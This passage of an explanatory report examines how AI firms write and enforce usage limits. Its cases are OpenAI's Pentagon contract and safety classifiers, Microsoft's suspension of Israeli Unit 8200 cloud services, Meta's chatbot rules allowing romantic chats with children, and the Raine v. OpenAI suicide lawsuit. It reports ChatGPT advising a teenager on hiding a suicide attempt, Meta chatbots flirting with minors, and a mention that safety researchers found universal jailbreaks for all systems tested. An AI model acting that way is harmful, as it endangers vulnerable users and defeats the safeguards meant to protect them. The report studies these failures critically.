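| Profile the habits and associates of every resident | Disputed, because the Pentagon could argue that purchased data is not "private" | Prohibited on an ordinary reading, unless analysis of data already held does not count as surveillance |

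The exception in the last row relies on what Laperruque describes as the government's long-held view that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching it later. The word "use" in the new clause weighs against this reading, but OpenAI has not published definitions of "tracking" or "monitoring". Residents on temporary visas may have no protection in any of these cases, because US surveillance law generally counts only citizens and permanent residents as "U.S. persons".

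New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer suggests that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed over a binding promise not to use Claude on this kind of commercial data. If so, either the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI to a limit it had refused Anthropic days earlier, or it reads the new clause more narrowly than OpenAI does.

### Whether the contract freezes current law

OpenAI says its limits would hold even if the rules were later weakened, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". Under that wording, changes to those laws and policies, including the Pentagon's own directive, would not loosen the limits.

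The published wording only partly supports the reading that the contract refers to the law as it stood at signing. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and the permission for "all lawful purposes" is also undated. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company intended the law at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten calls that reading highly non-standard, and its legal expert doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

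On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. One stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked in a letter to Hegseth what would protect service members and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

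The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. If a new version requires less human control, the contract would still keep the 2023 standard under OpenAI's interpretation. If the critics are right, the Pentagon would have relaxed a limit in OpenAI's contract without negotiating with the company.

### Cloud deployment, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on a technical limit as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, so the agreement cannot support them. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, as a human drone pilot does. Cloud-only deployment would rule out a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it would not stop a model from selecting targets for a connected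 one.

OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that monitors and restricts the model. The stack includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. OpenAI says it can run and update these classifiers itself to check that no one crosses its redlines. Google reportedly has far less control over its filters.

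It is unclear what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that is not public, according to Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides cared about the wording because they believed an "all legal use" clause would make it illegal to build in refusals of lawful requests. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, has suggested that the company may block some lawful uses, according to Astral Codex Ten. If Barak is right, the safety stack could enforce the redlines as OpenAI announced them, even where the contract is weaker. Users might still get around it, because researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

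As a third safeguard, engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A contract amendment dated 27 February, which Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The engineers may see more than a supplier normally would, but their job is also to make the system useful to the customer. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

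OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Suppliers usually have little right to end an ordinary US government contract over a breach by the government. HigherGov, a contracts database, lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible type that can include broader termination rights. It is not public whether OpenAI's agreement includes them.

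### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

Much of the criticism concerns the gap between OpenAI's public assurances and the contract text it has released. When asked on X whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data at scale, Mulligan answered that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, says this is false by the Pentagon's own account, and cites a declassified 2022 report on purchases of commercial data.

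Mulligan later told Transformer that OpenAI could not prevent an agency from buying commercial data, but that the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance "a binding condition of use". When asked which clause did this, neither Mulligan nor Barak identified one. Barak said both sides interpreted the contract as prohibiting bulk analysis and promised more detail, some of which came in the additions of 2 March.

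A spokesperson also said the system could not collect or analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that such qualifiers do not amount to a complete prohibition.

Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clarify it. Mulligan had written that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Secrecy is normal for classified work, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether another clause weakens the ones OpenAI published. Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the system.

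### The disputed clause on refusals

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026), Biddle published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same number, P00003.

OpenAI says that the document was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause. But the lawsuit requested only final documents, and none of those released was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

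The available evidence does not show which version the parties signed. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals even before the classified agreement. OpenAI would have to resist that pressure for its safety stack to block uses that the contract allows.

OpenAI told Biddle that its signed agreement still reflects all three redlines. A later Pentagon statement, reposted by Campfyre, lists OpenAI among eight companies supplying classified networks for "lawful operational use" and mentions none of the redlines. No breach has become public, nor has any later amendment to the surveillance or weapons clauses. On a classified network, the public would probably learn of a breach only if OpenAI ended the contract or someone with a clearance disclosed it.

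## Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it supplied to an Israeli military intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had already accepted Microsoft's terms and, if the reports were right, had been breaking them for years, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI argued with the Pentagon over what a contract would allow.

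### Where the rule appears

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees dated 25 September 2025, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". He added that it had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades.

The terms that customers accept are less direct. In the 2026 Acceptable Use Policy, which covers all its online services, Microsoft forbids customers to break the law or "violate the rights of others", but does not mention surveillance. In a separate code of conduct that covers only AI services, Microsoft forbids unlawful surveillance of a person, as well as "ongoing surveillance" or persistent tracking of an individual without valid consent. The ban on ongoing surveillance has no exception for governments and could cover lawful surveillance,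 but it would not obviously apply to recordings kept in ordinary cloud storage.

For stored recordings, the ban therefore depends on reading "the rights of others" to include the privacy of the people recorded. This reading is reasonable, though an army that considers its interceptions lawful could dispute it. In May 2025 Microsoft said its terms prohibited harm and illegal uses. In August it announced that they also prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft read a general clause broadly enough to stop a project, whereas Google could let one through by reading its weapons entry narrowly.

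The penalties differ too. A customer that breaks the AI code may lose access at Microsoft's sole discretion, but under the Acceptable Use Policy, Microsoft suspends a service only as far as reasonably necessary and normally gives notice.

### The review of sensitive uses

Microsoft also has an internal review for risky AI projects, which Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes. Any of three conditions triggers it:

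- The system might directly deny someone an important service, such as housing, insurance or healthcare.
- It might create a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm, for example in life-or-death military decisions.
- It might significantly restrict personal freedom, privacy or another human right, for example in policing.

An employee who notices one of these conditions reports the project. A local specialist and the company's Office of Responsible AI then gather the facts and look for earlier decisions on similar cases. Harder cases go to a working group of experts, and Microsoft's senior leadership decides those that are both new and high-impact. The committees may since have changed, because Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team that advises on higher-risk uses.

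Reviewers can require technical safeguards or staff training, narrow a project, or advise against it. In one case, a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes. Reviewers refused to support checks on drivers at traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough, but they allowed a trial inside prisons with human control and staff training.

Some uses also carry fixed restrictions. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) calls these "restricted uses", which the Office of Responsible AI defines and periodically updates. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires teams to check their systems against the definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year.

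Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in the year to June 2026, about 30% of them submitted by staff who build custom systems for customers. But a review starts only when someone reports a project, and the triggers concern AI, so a storage contract might never reach the reviewers. In its public accounts of the Israeli case, Microsoft does not say whether the intelligence unit's project went through this review.

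Microsoft sometimes makes exceptions to its ordinary terms. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency support to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes this support as "special access" beyond its standard commercial agreements, limited in time and in the services covered. This resembles a waiver procedure, but Microsoft does not identify who made the decisions. It maintains that it respected the privacy of civilians in Gaza.

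### From the first review to the September decision

According to a story carried by ArcaMax, Microsoft began an internal inquiry in early 2025 after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using more American technology in the war. Microsoft also hired an outside firm. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. They also had not found that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

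On 6 August The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, was storing phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* presents the joint findings, which drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area within Azure. This let the unit, which had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, store the calls of millions of people.

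The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian article, republished in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the call archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the same rate. Three intelligence sources alleged that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others defended it, saying it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

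Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had not known about the surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's denial. By the time Smith wrote to employees, Microsoft had told the ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions.

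Microsoft confirmed much less than the journalists had reported. It did not confirm that the stored files were phone calls, how many there were, or whether anyone had used them to choose targets.

### Enforcing a limit on data the supplier cannot see

Smith based the second review on two principles, the ban on mass surveillance and customer privacy. To protect that privacy, no one would open the ministry's files. The investigators instead worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These can show how much storage a customer bought, where it was, which AI services the customer used, and what Microsoft's staff wrote about the project, but not whether a particular file is an intercepted call.

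The same restriction probably explains much of the first review's failure. In May Microsoft had acknowledged that it could not see into software on customers' own machines or government cloud systems run by other suppliers. The reported archive was in Microsoft's own data centre, but the reviewers could not see its contents either. Smith thanked The Guardian in September because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

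Cloud providers have good reason not to inspect customers' files. Banks, hospitals and governments use cloud storage on the understanding that the provider will not read their data, and inspecting one customer's data on suspicion would worry the others. Monitoring is easier for AI services, where Microsoft's terms allow it to use automated classifiers to detect violations. These might catch a forbidden request to a model, but they would not reveal what is in a storage account.

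But Microsoft could have learned more without opening any files. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was, but could easily have guessed. Unit 8200 had told them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. It had also told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top-secret material. If these reports are accurate, the subsidiary had enough reason to ask questions that Alex Turner's draft terms for Google would probably have treated it as knowing about a violation.

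Microsoft could not see the files, but it could turn off the service that held them. Anthropic could not do the same to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Microsoft also invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This in effect put the burden of proof on the ministry, so Microsoft did not need to prove what the files contained.

### What Microsoft cut and what continued

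The decision covered particular cloud storage and AI services used by one unit. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept providing the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI tools, including translation. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by Microsoft employees, had demanded that Microsoft end all ties with the Israeli military.

Microsoft's decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian's sources described a large transfer of data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report and about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

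Unnamed military officials claimed in Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). Officials have a reason to play down a loss, and no one outside has verified their account. The claim about the backup is consistent with the reported transfer, but a backup alone would not replace the computing services the unit had used to search and analyse the calls.

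Berger argues that suppliers such as Microsoft can still be an important check on state surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But he asks how a company should decide which programmes are abusive, and whether its objection would extend from Azure to Word or Windows. If suppliers cut off services often, security agencies may stop relying on them, and the suppliers would lose their influence.

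### Why Microsoft acted

The Guardian's August report prompted Microsoft to open a second review. Microsoft had already heard general complaints from employees and the public, and its first review had cleared the company. The report was much more specific about the unit, the data and the location, and Microsoft cited its "precise allegations" when it opened the new review.

Employees had been protesting for months, and in late August some protesters occupied Smith's office. The protests made the issue harder to ignore, but the leaked documents and the Microsoft sources who spoke to journalists probably mattered more, because they supplied evidence that the first review had lacked. Investor pressure was weaker. In July, sixty investors with $80 million in shares asked for better oversight. In December, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess its human rights checks, according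 to The National (2026).

European law gave Microsoft another reason to act. As early as 2022, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes exposure to EU regulation as a material risk that alarmed Microsoft. That assessment mainly concerns the company's later investigation of its Israeli subsidiary. In September 2025 Smith cited only Microsoft's principles and terms, so it is unclear how much the law influenced the original decision.

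Microsoft was also freer to act than its competitors. Amazon and Google hold Israel's main government cloud contract, known as Nimbus, which Microsoft failed to win. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that people in the industry believe the two companies' agreements make it difficult for them to cancel services unilaterally.

The decision still cost Microsoft business. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By May 2026, according to estimates reported by Globes, Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

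### The 2026 findings and their consequences

In spring 2026 Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine its subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. In early May the company announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager there, would leave. Globes reported that the investigators suspected local managers of not being open with headquarters, and that several managers in the governance department had also left. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes Haimovich's departure directly to the review's findings, and describes a fear at headquarters that other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking Microsoft's terms.

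Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this explanation. In its announcement, quoted by The National (2026), the company described Haimovich as "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth. Globes also reported that Microsoft France would run the Israeli business temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynet.

On 4 June Microsoft published its final summary. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry had examined conflicts between some Israeli employees' duties to the company and their support for the military. The summary does not mention these conflicts or the staff departures.

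Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its rules apply as projects change, and more guidance for staff. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. The company is also reviewing how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments. This could matter a great deal in cases like this one, because an employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters. None of these measures would let Microsoft see what a customer stores, so it will still depend on what customers disclose and what staff or outsiders report.

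In August 2025 Microsoft had promised to publish the review's factual findings. The five-page summary adds little to what Smith had told employees, and The Decoder criticised the company for never examining the data itself. EFF and four other rights groups had asked for the findings in May. On 7 December 2026, the day before Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of legal groups was still demanding a full report, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

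The same day, the campaign groups Ekō and The Rights Forum filed a complaint with the Dutch data protection authority. The complaint relies on internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, which reportedly link data at a Dutch site to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) notes that fines for some privacy violations can reach 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The authority can investigate how Microsoft processes the data, so it could examine evidence that Microsoft's reviewers chose not to open.

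## Chatbot rules on minors and self-harm at Meta and OpenAI

Unlike a cloud provider, the developer of a consumer chatbot directly controls the material, because its own model writes the replies and its staff decide which ones are acceptable. Meta and OpenAI both wrote rules for their chatbots' replies, and lawsuits accuse both companies of making them too permissive for young users. The disputed rules at Meta cover romantic conversations with children, and those at OpenAI cover suicide and self-harm. In both cases, the alleged pressure came from the company's wish to keep people using the product, not from a powerful customer.

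### Meta's catalogue of acceptable replies

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the full report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. In more than 200 pages, Meta told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training its AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

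The standards are a list of redlines, a kind of document that outsiders rarely see. They show the limits mainly through examples, pairing acceptable replies with unacceptable ones.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with a child | "Romantic or sensual" conversation | Describing sexual actions to the child during roleplay |
| A child's appearance | Describing the child as attractive | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
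| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| Request for a topless picture of a celebrity | A picture of the celebrity holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |
| Request for a picture of a man disembowelling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The attack itself |

This resembles the two boundaries that the OECD article on redlines recommends. A contractor could apply most of these pairs fairly easily, but Meta had drawn the line in the wrong place. Its examples of acceptable replies included one admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The ban on describing a child as sexually desirable stopped at the age of 13, so a contractor could not apply it to a conversation involving a 14-year-old.

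Meta noted in the standards that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the document set only a minimum. That minimum still matters in training, because a developer has little reason to train a model to stop giving romantic replies to children if contractors mark them as acceptable.

### What Meta removed

After Reuters sent questions in August 2025, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to release the updated document.

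The permission for "romantic or sensual" conversation covered a whole category, and several departments had approved it, so it is less likely to have been an oversight than a single mistaken example in a 200-page document would be. If Stone's account is right, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules, and the people training its chatbots were working from the more permissive one.

Two US senators wrote letters asking how this had happened. Hawley (2025) demanded that Meta provide every version of the standards, the names of those who approved them, and any known gaps and exceptions. Markey asked how Meta adds examples to the standards and who approves each one (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Together, they requested much of the information that a complete register entry would already contain.

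Later in 2025 Meta changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm, according to The Decoder (2025).

### What the New Mexico documents disclosed

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the design of its social media platforms and the exploitation of children on them. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won access to chatbot records at a hearing on 7 November 2025, although Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

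Some of those records became public on 26 January 2026. They indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). News reports describe three sets of internal documents:

- **A summary from February 2024.** It recorded Zuckerberg's view that companions should be less restricted than safety teams proposed, on a principle of "choice and non-censorship". Meta would still block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers.
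- **Employee messages from March 2024.** One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing "Mark's decision". The messages also mention work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 could access.
- **An email from Nick Clegg, then head of global policy.** Clegg warned that sexualised conversations could become the main way teenagers used the product, and that the public would react badly.

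Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages. The documents record what other people understood him to have decided. The message about parental controls is the weakest evidence of his decisions, because its author was repeating what the AI group's leaders had said about him.

Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively. According to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, Stone said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users" and that adults should not be able to create under-age companions for romantic purposes.

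Meta's answer and the state's allegation could both be true, because Zuckerberg could have forbidden explicit conversations and still allowed romantic ones. The standards that Reuters found in 2025 similarly permitted romance but forbade descriptions of sexual acts. The documents make it harder to believe that this permission was a drafting mistake, because staff had discussed romantic chatbots for under-18s more than a year earlier. They do not prove that Zuckerberg saw the standards.

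Zuckerberg reportedly rejected the stricter limits that safety staff wanted. Those limits were never in force, so his decisions were not waivers. When a chief executive rejects a proposed redline, the company has no exception to log. The public would probably not have learned of the proposals without the lawsuit.

The documents are less clear about motive. "Choice and non-censorship" is an argument about users' freedom rather than engagement. Clegg's email suggests that at least one executive expected sexualised chat to be popular with teenagers, but it does not show that Zuckerberg wanted it for that reason.

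The state's expert witness, computer scientist Damon McCoy, cited internal Meta tests in which chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. If typical failure rates were anywhere near that maximum, Meta could not have fixed the problem by rewriting its standards.

### The verdict and the chatbot order

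In the first of the case's two phases, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the safety of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict concerned what Meta had told young users about its platforms and did not decide who had set the rules for chatbots.

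Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. The two awards total $942 million.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) has one short section on chatbots. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. Judge Biedscheid found such misuse "reasonably expected". He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed.

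He therefore ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The order bans outright something Meta's own standards had once classed as acceptable.

The order does not set a permitted failure rate for the ban or define "romantic". Biedscheid was more exact elsewhere, limiting teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined and requiring Meta to improve its detection of new child abuse images by at least 5%. Read literally, "prevent" allows no failures, which would be hard to achieve at Instagram's scale. It had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. If 1% of them tried a romantic conversation once a month, and the safeguards failed once in 1,000 attempts, about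 two conversations a month would still break the order.

The state had asked for an independent monitor, but Biedscheid refused because the proposed standards were too vague. Meta must instead file a compliance report with the court twice a year, and the state can seek penalties for breaches. Meta's executives cannot relax the minimum standards for protecting teenagers on their own, because any weakening requires the state's written agreement or a court order.

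Biedscheid was unwilling to restrict infinite scrolling, autoplay or recommendation algorithms, partly because Meta's competitors use them too and were not parties to the case. He also thought such restrictions might violate free-speech protections and the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He raised neither objection to the chatbot ban, although other companies also offer chatbots. One possible reason is the distinction Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School drew, when Reuters published the standards, between a platform letting a user post troubling material and the platform itself producing it.

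Meta said it would appeal. After the March verdict, its head of litigation strategy, Ethan Davis, had argued that such cases "threaten to erode fundamental principles of free speech", according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that Meta has no deadline to introduce the measures, which apply only in New Mexico. No appeal ruling had become public by early December 2026.

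### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco, alleging wrongful death, negligence and a defective product.

Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and after one attempt it advised him on hiding the signs. OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content.

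The family alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, redirected Raine to help or flagged his messages for human review. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint contrasts this alleged failure with OpenAI's blocking of requests for copyrighted material. The family also wants ChatGPT to verify users' ages and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

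On 22 October 2025 the family also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm protections by revising its Model Spec two months before Raine died (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). The Model Spec is the published document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave.

### Testing the claim against the Model Spec

The table combines the wording quoted by Futurism with an account of the February 2025 version in TIME.

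| Period | Rule on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Before May 2024, as the lawsuit describes it | Refuse to engage |
| May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and give crisis resources when applicable. Do not "change or quit the conversation". |
| February 2025 | Treat the subject as a risky situation and "take extra care". A list of disallowed content omits self-harm, but OpenAI kept an instruction on the subject elsewhere. |

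The quoted wording supports part of the family's claim. By May 2024 OpenAI wanted its models to continue these conversations. If the family is right about the earlier rule, OpenAI had changed its approach from refusing to responding with care. But the change came eleven months before Raine's death, not two.

Accounts of the February 2025 change differ. The family says it removed self-harm from a list of forbidden content, whereas TIME reports that OpenAI introduced the list in that version. If the list was new, OpenAI chose to leave self-harm off it. That choice still matters because, according to the family, the list included intellectual property violations. But the instruction that OpenAI kept elsewhere means that self-harm did not simply become permitted.

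The family also argues that a February instruction to try to prevent "imminent" harm set the bar too high for someone who had discussed suicide for months. This criticism is reasonable whichever description of the list is right, because a model that responds only to signs of immediate danger may miss a risk that builds gradually.

The Model Spec shows how OpenAI intended ChatGPT to behave, but a new version does not show when, or how well, OpenAI trained a model to follow it. Some of the alleged replies also seem to break the May 2024 rules, since helping a teenager hide a suicide attempt is the opposite of encouraging him to seek support. The rules may have been too loose, or ChatGPT may have failed to follow them. If ChatGPT failed to follow them, the case would involve non-enforcement as well as rewriting. That would also fit the family's separate allegation that OpenAI rushed the release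 of GPT-4o, the model involved.

### OpenAI's response and the position in court

OpenAI is contesting the suit. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls such cases "tragic and complex" and says the company will start with the facts and make its case respectfully. In a September 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described ChatGPT users who died by suicide as people the product had failed to save, which TIME notes is different from accepting responsibility for their deaths.

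On the day the original lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published a post promising to improve its safeguards with stronger protection in longer conversations, better ways to calm users in crisis, more precise blocking of content and easier access to emergency services. OpenAI also said that GPT-5, released earlier that month, had made significant progress in avoiding emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that both companies then added new rules for teenagers.

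The promise about longer conversations addresses the conditions of Raine's case, in which he spent hours a day with ChatGPT. But these changes are not an admission that the old rules caused his death.

As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on whether the rule changes contributed to his death. Other families have since sued. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in the same court, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

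### When "with care" can replace "never"

There is a serious case for OpenAI's decision to stop refusing to discuss suicide. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not have told anyone else. A flat refusal could feel like rejection and discourage them from trying again. It would also end the conversation before the chatbot could suggest a crisis line. A blanket ban would also turn away a worried parent or someone grieving after a suicide. The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" makes sense if OpenAI was trying to avoid these harms.

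That argument does not justify Meta's permission for chatbots to flirt with children. Relaxing an absolute rule is easiest to defend when the rule itself hurts the people it is meant to protect, and a child loses little when a chatbot refuses to flirt.

A rule that requires a model to discuss a subject with care is harder to follow than one that requires it to refuse. The model can refuse correctly by recognising the subject and declining. But a rule of care requires it to judge every reply, often over weeks, and a single bad answer can do great damage. Reviewers also find violations harder to identify, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply was careful enough.

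OpenAI could have set different rules for different parts of a conversation about self-harm. A model can keep talking about a person's feelings while always refusing to discuss methods or help conceal an attempt. The family's proposal would apply at a similar point but end the conversation, which could leave the user alone when they most need support.

A rule of care also needs a point at which the company stops relying on the model alone. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages in Raine's case, which could have triggered a stop-rule such as human review after a set number of serious flags. But ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and if one in a thousand reached the threshold, reviewers would face 700,000 cases a week, many of them false alarms involving very private conversations. A higher threshold would mean fewer reviews but would delay help for some users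 in real danger.

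## Axon's ethics board and the limits of advice

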